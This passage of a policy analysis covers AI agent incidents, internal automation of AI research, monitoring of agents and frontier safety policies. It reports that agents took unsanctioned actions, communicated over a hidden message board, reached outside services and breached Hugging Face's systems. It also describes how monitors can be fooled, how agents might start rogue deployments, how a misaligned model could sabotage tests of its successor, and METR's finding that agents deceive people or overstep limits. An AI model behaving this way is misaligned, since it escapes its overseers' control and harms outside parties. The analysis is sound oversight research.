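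The early failures also resembled the later one, so premise 4 fits OpenAI's case poorly. Agents had been using Artifactory to communicate and reach the internet since May. OpenAI did not act firmly enough on a bad record, rather than being misled by a good one. The premise fits AISI better, because AISI had judged open internet access acceptable with earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that decision quickly enough as models improved.

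OpenAI could stop its agents within hours of deciding to, but by then Hugging Face had already ended the attack on its own systems. Stopping the agents could not make the copied data private again. Failures can also go unnoticed for months even when records exist. Anthropic did not discover its January incident until August, while gathering transcripts for METR.

Publishing the findings helped other organisations, but not immediately. Anthropic found its first three incidents within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure. AISI's agents began their unsanctioned actions on July 25, four days after the disclosure, in a test that still gave them open internet access.

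## Handing AI research to agents inside the companies

OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face breach, so a cautious public launch could not have revealed the danger. The model was in internal deployment, which means that a company uses a model itself, often before or without releasing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that three Anthropic models finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November. Companies therefore tend to use their strongest models internally first, where the models may have access to the company's code, training runs and tests for the next model.

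Staged release does not cover this period. Developers usually publish safety reports when a model goes on sale, and Pistillo and colleagues point out that these reports describe one model, not how the company organises its research. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodically assessing the whole company is a more promising way to judge the risk.

Internal use can also serve as a first stage of gradual deployment. OpenAI, for example, gave staff limited access to its long-horizon model and found unexpected failures. How well this works depends on how much people still do themselves. Pistillo and colleagues write that a company can delegate three things to agents, namely doing the research, reviewing it and deciding what to do next. They call this delegation "Handoff" and consider it complete when agents develop their own successors without any human direction, work, review or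 authorisation.

### Doing the research

By November 2026, Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic added to its products and research systems. Code is only part of research, so Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes an index of how much AI research and development is done by AI. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Anthropic's own models rated the company's work using Slack messages and other internal records. The shares in this table are derived from the main results reported in Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

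| Level | What the AI does | Share of work, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL5 | Handles everything, from finding a problem to putting the solution into use | None |
| AL4, "leads" | Completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises | 26% |
| AL3, "collaborates" | Does large parts of a task under close human direction | More than 64% |
| AL0 to AL2 | Does less, or nothing | Less than 10% |

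Claude had led less than 1% of the work in February. The rise to 26% in six months is very fast, but it may exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts as "leads" only when Claude's contribution passes a threshold, so if many tasks were just below it in February, a modest improvement could have moved them all above it. The ratings also depend on what employees happened to write down and on one company's models judging their own contributions.

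Pistillo and colleagues warn that a low company-wide average for automation could hide a line of research in which agents lead every task. They cite an Anthropic project in which agents designed every experiment and people did little except set the direction.

In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. In November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday. These figures measure effort, not progress, since an agent can spend days on a useless experiment. But they show how much activity people or automated systems have to check.

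### Checking the agents

OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics, took about 10,000 agents 88 hours. They produced 130 billion tokens, the small units of text that language models process. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that reading them all would take one person 3,500 to 4,500 years of full-time work. A computer could verify the proof, so nobody had to read them. There is no equivalent automatic check that an agent has not quietly weakened a safety test, so companies use other AI models to review what their agents do.

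Anthropic has two layers of such monitoring on its main platform. An online monitor checks every action before it happens. In August it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly 21,000 of them, or about one in 47,000. An offline monitor reads transcripts afterwards and flags about 100,000 a week. Other AI systems then filter these, and about 50 a week reach a person.

Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but readers can estimate it from the rate of flags. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the offline monitor flags one or two transcripts per thousand.

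| | At two flags per thousand | At one flag per thousand |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged transcripts a week | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| All transcripts a week | 50 million | 100 million |
| Transcripts people review | 50 | 50 |
| Share people review | 0.0001%, or one in a million | 0.00005%, or one in two million |

The summary by Pistillo and colleagues puts the share below 0.01%, a cautious upper limit at least 100 times higher than either result. They infer from OpenAI's reporting that 0.001% to 0.01% of its internal coding sessions went to human review.

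The result for Anthropic is a rough estimate. Combined with the billion decisions in August, it implies only two to five decisions per transcript, which seems few for a research agent, so the company may count decisions and transcripts in different ways. The estimate also covers only dedicated safety review. Employees see much more in their ordinary work, when they read an agent's results or test its code.

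The monitors pick the 50 most worrying transcripts, so these are not a random sample. Fifty could be enough in a quiet week if the monitors rank transcripts well. But the safety reviewers will never see a dangerous transcript that the monitors overlook, and reading twice as many of the monitors' choices might not help. The tiny percentage therefore matters less than how often the whole system misses something, and nobody has published how often that happens. Anthropic acknowledges that it did not extensively evaluate the stages in which AI summarises the flagged transcripts and people review them. OpenAI lists reliability standards for its human reviewers as future work.

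Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring the miss rate by planting deliberate flaws, such as code with a backdoor, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the people. American airports already do a similar test by projecting fake images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. People may be more alert if they suspect a test, so the real miss rate could be higher than the measured one.

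Catching a problem also helps only if someone stops it in time. In one incident OpenAI disclosed, an agent found a way to reach an outside chatbot. A monitor flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but OpenAI took another two and a half hours to stop the run. A large incident could also produce far more flags than people can handle. At 50 reviews a week, 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. A company would work faster in an emergency, but it is unclear whether it could work fast enough.

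### Deciding what comes next

Companies have delegated decisions to agents less than any other part of AI research. People still set the broad direction of research and make the main decisions, such as whether to start an expensive training run, release a model or relax the monitoring of agents. At the leading companies, these decisions belong to chief executives, chief scientists and safety committees.

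Agents already influence these decisions without making them. They generate tests for new models, then filter, summarise and analyse the results, so an executive who decides on a release may be relying on an agent's account of whether the model is safe. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which people made research decisions with help from an AI agent that had secretly been assigned an option to favour. They chose that option 86% of the time. The size of the agent's influence depends on how often they would have chosen it anyway, and executives deciding on a release would presumably take more care. But the trial is a reason to doubt that decisions approved by people always reflect their own judgement.

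Anthropic is considering a rule that people must review and approve certain decisions as agents take on more research, but it has not said which decisions. Pistillo and colleagues want every company to publish a list of the decisions that require human approval, report any case in which an agent made one of these decisions, and test the people in charge with deliberately flawed proposals. They recommend that CAISI, a US government centre for AI standards, turn these measures into a reporting standard.

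A firm could keep humans in charge of go/no-go decisions with little delay. These decisions are far rarer than code edits, so a day of human thought before each one would slow research much less than a human check on every experiment. Amdahl's law implies that human checks limit overall speed more as agents do the other work faster, which creates pressure to remove the checks. That pressure should be weaker for go/no-go decisions, at least until agents can produce a new model in days.

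### How much faster research has become

The most detailed outside evidence on how delegation affects the pace of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. It had access to test scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys and documents, and about 15 interviews with key staff, according to long extracts in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

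METR measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of an index that combines models' scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing this against the other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

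Training compute had not been growing any faster than before, so it did not explain the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's rough estimate that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, so the role of AI seems to have grown since then. AI mostly assisted human researchers rather than replacing them.

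Employees gave much higher estimates. In informal Slack polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because people answered with little effort. Even if the estimates were right, the company as a whole could be only twice as fast, for example if AI made 55% of the research process 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged.

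The index may overstate the acceleration, since its tasks have answers that are easy to check and Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It may also understate the acceleration, because practical usefulness has sometimes grown faster than the index. Safety research could be falling behind if it depends more on judgement and less on tasks with checkable answers.

Outsiders cannot easily settle such questions. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces an explanation by Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to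 go faster. The second reason is a real safety concern, and it supports the same secrecy as the commercial one.

The assessment is still valuable, because Anthropic's own reports had been less reliable on this subject. METR (2026) found that the company's February report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. METR also judged that the public version of the August report understated the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Part of the difficulty is that public models lag behind internal ones. Anthropic had estimated a 1.7-times acceleration when it released Haiku 5.5, and METR's figure was higher because it included newer models that nobody outside the company could use.

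Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatic acceleration caused by AI. On November 2, the company warned investors that it might soon meet the threshold. Three days later, Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that, based on her reading of the assessment and the policy, Anthropic had already met it. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on November 10 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Since either expected or observed acceleration is enough under the policy, the announcement does not settle whether Cotra was right about the models already in use.

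Faster research makes gradual deployment harder even if every model is well behaved. A company that reviews its safeguards every six months now faces as much new capability at each review as it used to face in a year. To keep its steps the same size, it would have to review its safeguards twice as often or slow down. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this because it had changed its mind about the possible bottlenecks several times.

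### How a flaw could pass to the next model

The greater fear is that a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its developers did not intend, could help to build and check its own successor. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle". Agents already generate and filter training data, and supply some of the feedback used to reward new models during training. A misaligned agent could use this work to pass on its goals, and could sabotage the tests that would reveal them. The company might then give the successor even more of the research. Each generation would be more capable than the last, so the same misalignment could do more harm.

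These problems can arise even if no model is scheming. A model that has learned to satisfy a grader instead of doing the task might reward the same habit in its successor, then miss it in testing because it has the same blind spot.

How long a flaw would last depends on how likely the successor is to inherit it and how likely the tests are to then miss it. In a hypothetical case where a flawed model passes on its flaw 90% of the time and the tests miss 90% of inherited flaws, the next model also goes into use with the flaw 81% of the time. The flaw would then last for an average of 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3 generations. If an independent test missed only 10% of inherited flaws, the chance would fall to 9% and the average to 1.1 generations. Independent testing could therefore break the cycle even if the company didn't know how to prevent models from passing on flaws, as long as the flawed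 model could not corrupt the test.

Existing tests may not reliably detect misaligned models. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic deliberately trained a misaligned model called "Hacker-Opus", and that standard tests failed to distinguish models of this kind from Anthropic's ordinary ones. Models have also become better at recognising tests and behaving differently in them.

No model is yet known to have passed on a harmful goal in this way, though. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. The accidental version of the cycle is more plausible on present evidence, since it needs only habits that models already have.

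### What monitoring can still catch

Handing review to AI may be safer because there is so much to read. Reviewing 50 million transcripts a week at five minutes each would take more than 100,000 full-time reviewers. People are also poor at this kind of work: the testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Claude Code's auto mode caught. An agent trying to sabotage research would be much harder to spot than an obviously dangerous command, but tired people would probably struggle to notice it too.

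AI can also do more safety research as it becomes more capable. In one week in July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety work. In the AI-driven part of that research, the share was about 12%. One week is a small sample, and according to Pistillo and colleagues, a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through METR's later assessment. Still, these figures give some reason to think that safety research need not fall behind as AI research is automated.

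METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) provides the best evidence that companies could contain a misaligned agent. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR then assessed whether agents were able to start a "rogue deployment" (a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission), whether they might try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

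METR concluded that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but could not make it very robust. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. This is reassuring about a company's ability to respond once it suspected a rogue deployment, but less so about how soon it would suspect one. OpenAI's agents later used a hidden message board for two months before anyone stopped them.

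A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misaligned model and trying to defeat the company's monitors. The researcher disabled or fooled them with modest effort. METR still thought this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to plan in written reasoning that a monitor could see. The monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

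The companies had some influence over the published report. Each could have withdrawn without public notice before approving the use of its private information, and each could remove such information from the report. METR admits that it left out some unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on its conclusions. But the companies had no right to approve the report as a whole, and METR stands by its judgement.

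A bigger problem with that judgement is its age. In May, METR already expected agents to become substantially better at sustaining rogue deployments within months. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that leading models were becoming harder to monitor. METR also made its assessment when Claude led almost none of Anthropic's research, so it cannot establish that the company could still regain control after agents had taken over much of the work of building and testing its models.

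## Who decides when the next step may be taken

In most of these cases, the company that stood to gain from the next step also decided whether the step was safe. Several AI developers have published rules for such decisions. These safety policies set a capability threshold, list the safeguards a model needs once it reaches the threshold, and require a pause if those safeguards are not ready.

Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have followed, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns models that could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make biological or chemical weapons. In May 2025, Anthropic activated the matching safeguards, which include protection against theft of the model and classifiers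 that block dangerous requests and answers.

This part of the gate worked. Anthropic (2026) reports that the policy pushed its staff to build better classifiers, at a reasonable cost. When the company could not tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it added the safeguards anyway. But the policy covers only catastrophic risks, so permission for an agent to message strangers or run commands unreviewed does not normally have to pass through this gate.

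### From a pause to a plan

The original policy implied that Anthropic would pause training if its models improved faster than it could prepare safeguards. It also contained an exception based on other developers' behaviour, and Anthropic widened that exception over time.

| Version | If the safeguards are not ready | How other developers matter |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | Pause | Anthropic may loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a catastrophe |
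| 2.0, October 2024 | Do not train or deploy the model | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if another developer passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent ones |
| 3.0, February 2026 | No general duty to pause | Anthropic must delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |

Anthropic gave several reasons for the 2026 rewrite. Its tests often could not show whether a model had passed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking others to act. American politics had turned towards competitiveness and away from regulation. Some later safeguards looked impossible for one company to build, since a RAND report had found that nobody could yet protect a model from the most capable state hackers. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards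 or a pause.

Anthropic's policy now separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. At the threshold for automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, even if the developer's own staff try to misuse them. Anthropic itself promises to keep and analyse records of all critical AI development, test its models' alignment, and publish its findings with at least one outside review, but it does not promise to meet the recommended standard alone.

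Two new kinds of document partly replace the pause. Risk Reports, published every three to six months, assess the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some that it uses only internally. The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists public, nonbinding goals. One was to find weaknesses in Anthropic's biological and chemical weapons safeguards at least as well as hundreds of outside testers could. Anthropic's own assessment, recorded in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), is that it met this goal in October, almost three months early.

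An appendix on competitors in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July 8, describes two situations in which the company would still have to delay. Both involve models that pass the threshold for automated research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it must delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument, it must delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

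Neither duty applies if a close competitor is careless, or if Anthropic cannot tell whether it is. That is when the pressure to cut safety is greatest, so the commitment is weakest in the most dangerous kind of race. Anthropic made explicit in April that it can still choose to pause.

On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's most advanced threshold, which concerns acceleration caused by AI. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet the threshold by itself (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop anything unless it also had the required evidence about its competitors.

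### Would a lone pause make things worse?

Anthropic's main argument against promising to pause is that the least careful developers would then set the pace of development, and careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research and influence the industry.

Suppose three firms are equally likely to build a very powerful AI first. The chance of a disaster is 10% if the most careful firm wins and 40% if either of the others does, so the overall risk is 30%. If the careful firm drops out and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 40%. But if the other two then feel less rushed and each becomes careful enough to cut its own risk to 25%, the overall risk falls to 25%, which is lower than before the careful firm dropped out.

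Anthropic's argument therefore depends on it being more careful than its competitors and on them not slowing down enough in response. Outsiders cannot easily check either assumption. Any firm that believes it is the careful one can make the same argument, even if that belief is wrong.

Williams and Freund think a pause would also have been a credible signal of serious danger and could have prompted governments to act. They doubt that publishing a report that calls the risk unacceptable would have the same effect if the company continued anyway. They fear that other companies will weaken their own commitments without becoming more transparent.

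Even so, they came to view the rewrite more favorably as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They also note that Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. They would still have liked more unconditional promises, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before the company deploys models above a certain capability.

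Others put more weight on the broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that people had relied on it and that withdrawing it makes future agreements harder, between companies and with governments. This matters for the race because a firm will hold back in return for a rival's promise only if it expects the rival to keep it.

### Did competition cause the change?

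There is direct evidence that market pressure led Anthropic to drop its promise to pause dangerous AI development. In the policy itself, Anthropic gives the behaviour of other developers as its reason. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company might exaggerate this reason, since blaming rivals is more flattering than admitting that it wants the revenue, but either motive would come from the market.

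Competition was only part of the cause, since the ambiguous tests would have been a problem even for a company with no rivals. But such a company could have waited when a safeguard proved impossible, so competition helps to explain why Anthropic dropped the pause instead of using it.

Several other events happened around the same time but did not necessarily cause the rewrite. On February 24, the day Anthropic published version 3.0, the US defence secretary gave the company until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use of Claude, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. That dispute was about surveillance and autonomous weapons, not pauses. Anthropic had also already set at least one goal for its new Roadmap by February 19, so the ultimatum can hardly have caused the rewrite.

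The timing of another change is more suggestive. On February 10, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of a junior researcher, but Anthropic (2026) admitted that it was becoming harder to rule this out with confidence. Reaching that threshold would have required the company to make a detailed case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models. Two weeks later, it replaced the threshold with a much higher one and no longer promised to make that case. The timing fits the theory that Anthropic raised the threshold because its models were about to reach it, but it fits equally well with the company's explanation that the old thresholds were too vague to use.

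OpenAI also made its safeguards depend on what competitors do. In April 2025 it added a clause to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, that lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. These conditions limit when OpenAI can follow a less careful competitor, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has met them.

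A dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 showed how much room for interpretation such policies can leave. OpenAI classified the model as highly capable in cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing it without the protections against misalignment that the company's framework required at that level. OpenAI answered that those protections were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods, and it believed the model could not. It acknowledged that the framework's wording was ambiguous and said it had complied with the law.

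OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex on the same day that Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The two companies were plainly racing, but that is not evidence that OpenAI left out a safeguard to win. OpenAI did not invoke its clause about competitors, and whether it read the framework correctly does not depend on what Anthropic did.

At least one company has also delayed its next steps despite competition. Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from release between February and June 2026, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, thinks the company probably lost much of a several-month lead as a result. It also postponed training its next model from November to January. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company used the time to move staff to security and fix more than 18,000 internal security problems.

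Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders cannot verify the postponement, because only Anthropic knew the original date. The blog still believes it happened, since Anthropic had also told investors about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement to them could have legal consequences. Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule in the meantime, so the delay may have cost it little in current sales.

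### What the law already requires

The accusation against OpenAI mattered legally because of SB 53, a California law passed in 2025 that requires leading developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union has a code of practice for developers of general-purpose AI. These rules give a company's promises some legal force, but they mostly let the company decide what to promise. Unlike California's rules for robotaxis, they do not require a company to get government approval before releasing a model.

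Making promises enforceable can also encourage companies to promise less. Anthropic keeps a separate legal compliance document alongside its main policy. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, complains that the compliance document contains no binding provisions on internal deployment.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, on human oversight, requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can understand their limits, override their output and stop them. The design must also enable supervisors to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too much. A permission prompt that users approve almost automatically would meet that requirement poorly.

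The AI Act originally set August 2026 as the starting date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2027 for most of the uses covered, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. A general coding agent is not covered, so Article 14 would not govern whether it may delete a database without asking. A narrower rule in EU data protection law already applies, and generally gives people a right to human intervention when a computer alone makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects on them.

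### Proposals for an outside gate

In June 2026, Amodei proposed a stronger check in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He compares advanced AI to aircraft, which must pass technical tests before they carry passengers. Independent testers would examine every model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. The government could then block or reverse a release. Before this proposal, Anthropic had mainly supported laws requiring companies to disclose their tests, because it thought that detailed rules written too early would miss the real risks.

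In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Amodei (2026) took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He cited the acceleration of AI research and the breach of Hugging Face, and argued that a swarm of more capable agents with similar goals could have done catastrophic damage. In 2023 he had seen little use in a pause, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how agents might go wrong, but he thinks researchers could now learn a great deal from an extra year or two.

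In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The outline's main elements are as follows.

- Companies would assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
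- The government could block the release, training or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.
- A company would have to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation.

The June proposal mostly covered release, so it would have applied too late to prevent the Hugging Face breach, which began in an internal test. The November outline covers internal use as well. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* (2026) notes that Amodei would also bar companies from training or deploying models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match, but he does not give values for them. An agency would have to set the thresholds, and Anthropic's experience suggests that the agency would struggle to tell when a model had reached one.

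Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and OpenAI has committed to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that neither company has yet given the evaluators everything an employee could see, partly to protect trade secrets. He also worries that a reluctant company could satisfy a law on risk reports without revealing much.

### How a common rule changes the race

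In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a firm that takes precautions falls behind rivals that skip them. A rule that slows every firm equally removes this disadvantage. The table covers two firms with equal prospects, each of which gains only if it wins and its AI is safe. Without such a rule, each firm takes half of the possible precautions.

| Precautions | A wins safely | B wins safely | Disaster |
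|---|---|---|---|
| Both take half | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| A takes all, B takes half | 12.5% | 44% | 44% |
| Both take all | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A takes all, B secretly takes 82% | 33% | 54% | 12% |

If only firm A becomes careful, its chance of a safe win is halved. If both firms do, each one's chance is twice what it was at the start, so even a selfish firm should want a common rule. But B can gain a little more by cheating, and it does best by skipping about 18% of the precautions. The rule therefore needs inspectors, and the embedded evaluators' main purpose is to fill that role.

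The second row also partly supports Anthropic's critics, because A's caution slightly reduces the risk of disaster even when A is the only cautious firm. However, the two firms in this model start out equally careful, and A contributes to safety only by not causing a disaster itself. Anthropic's argument is about a careful firm whose research and influence also make others safer.

### What a wait can and cannot reveal

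During a waiting period, a company could still use the new model for safety research and continue capability research with older models, so the wait delays progress by less than its length might suggest. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimated the effect with a forecasting model from his organisation, the AI Futures Project. A wait of 60 to 90 days for every improved model, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

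Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout the acceleration would delay the same two milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively. He also estimates that Anthropic's six-week postponement of training delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the rest of its research continues. The mathematician Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days absurdly short. If extremely dangerous AI is six generations away, as he supposes it might be, the waits would add up to only 12 weeks.

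What people could learn in that time matters more. Suppose testers run 1,000 realistic sessions a day and see no serious failure. By the rule of three, they could conclude after 14 days that the serious failure rate is probably below one in 4,700, and after 90 days that it is probably below one in 30,000. But if a company then ran 50 million sessions a week, a rate of one in 30,000 would still mean about 1,700 serious failures a week. A longer wait can reveal moderately rare failures, but not the rarest ones that matter at that scale.

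During a wait, testers also cannot observe the use that people are worried about, because it is not yet allowed. They could watch the model write ordinary software and do safety research, but not take over a company's work on its successor. They could simulate that work, but a model that recognises the test may behave better than it otherwise would. As with Waymo's move from city streets to freeways, some failures might appear only after the new use is allowed.

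More time also doesn't help if people don't act on what they find. Before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI's agents had been leaving messages for one another for about as long as the shorter wait that Amodei proposes. Staff let the test continue despite an alert. A waiting period would have been more useful if OpenAI had needed an outsider's agreement to resume.

### The leaked bill

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, independent evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would regularly examine the leading companies and their models. The companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the fee did not depend on the result. Infobae's *Anthropic pidió al Congreso de EEUU una ley de IA* (2026) explains that an evaluator who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to inform the department within 72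 hours. The department could then ask a federal judge to block the model, but only if the model threatened to kill more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

Safety advocates thought this process would almost never stop a model. Calvin argued that the bill would leave people less protected than existing law, because the judge would have to weigh the harm to the developer but not the harm to the public from letting the model go ahead. The bill would also override state laws such as SB 53 and prevent states from ordering a model's suspension themselves.

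The threshold also fits badly with gradual deployment, which depends on acting while failures are still small. The Hugging Face breach killed nobody and did little economic damage, so a regulator who had to prove an imminent catastrophe might have been unable to act on it. California's DMV, by contrast, could bar Waymo from freeways after incidents that caused no reported injuries.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, asked whether the bill met Anthropic's own condition that a federal law should replace state laws only if it was at least as strong as the company's proposals. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, promised to rewrite the section on state laws and agreed that it was probably time to revisit the 50-death threshold. He defended the court's role as a check on abuse. He also said, as quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand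 Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that the draft left out some of the company's newer ideas, including those on pacing.

In his November essay, Amodei moved closer to the critics. He wrote that federal rules should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that obeying them should not protect a company from lawsuits when it has failed to take reasonable care. This would preserve the pressure from courts.

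### Capture, collusion and China

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI" and, according to Axios, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves established firms by keeping out competitors. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, makes the same charge and raises particular concern about open-source AI. A developer cannot recall a model once anyone can download it, so mandatory tests might be hardest on companies that release models this way.

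Amodei replied that both sides oversimplify regulation and that its effects depend on the specific rules. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) quotes his claim that Anthropic tries hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies. The November plan would apply only to those companies, and one with a three-month lead could lose most of it during a 90-day waiting period. Licensing and testing, however, have fixed costs that a rich company can pay more easily than a newcomer approaching the threshold. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore stronger against licensing and testing than against the waiting period.

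Companies that try to slow down without a law face accusations of collusion. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had formed an illegal agreement among competitors by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption so that companies could discuss safety. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work need not wait for an exemption. A law that imposed the same wait on every company would avoid much of the problem, because no company would need an agreement with a rival.

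American law cannot impose a wait on Chinese developers. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build very powerful AI first. He thinks the United States can accept moderate delays if it also restricts exports of advanced chips and China's use of foreign data centres. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead. He therefore wants an immediate pause in AI research and an attempt to negotiate a slowdown with China. If the talks failed, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China. By his estimates, a lead of five months would cover the proposed waiting period, but not the delay he thinks safety requires.
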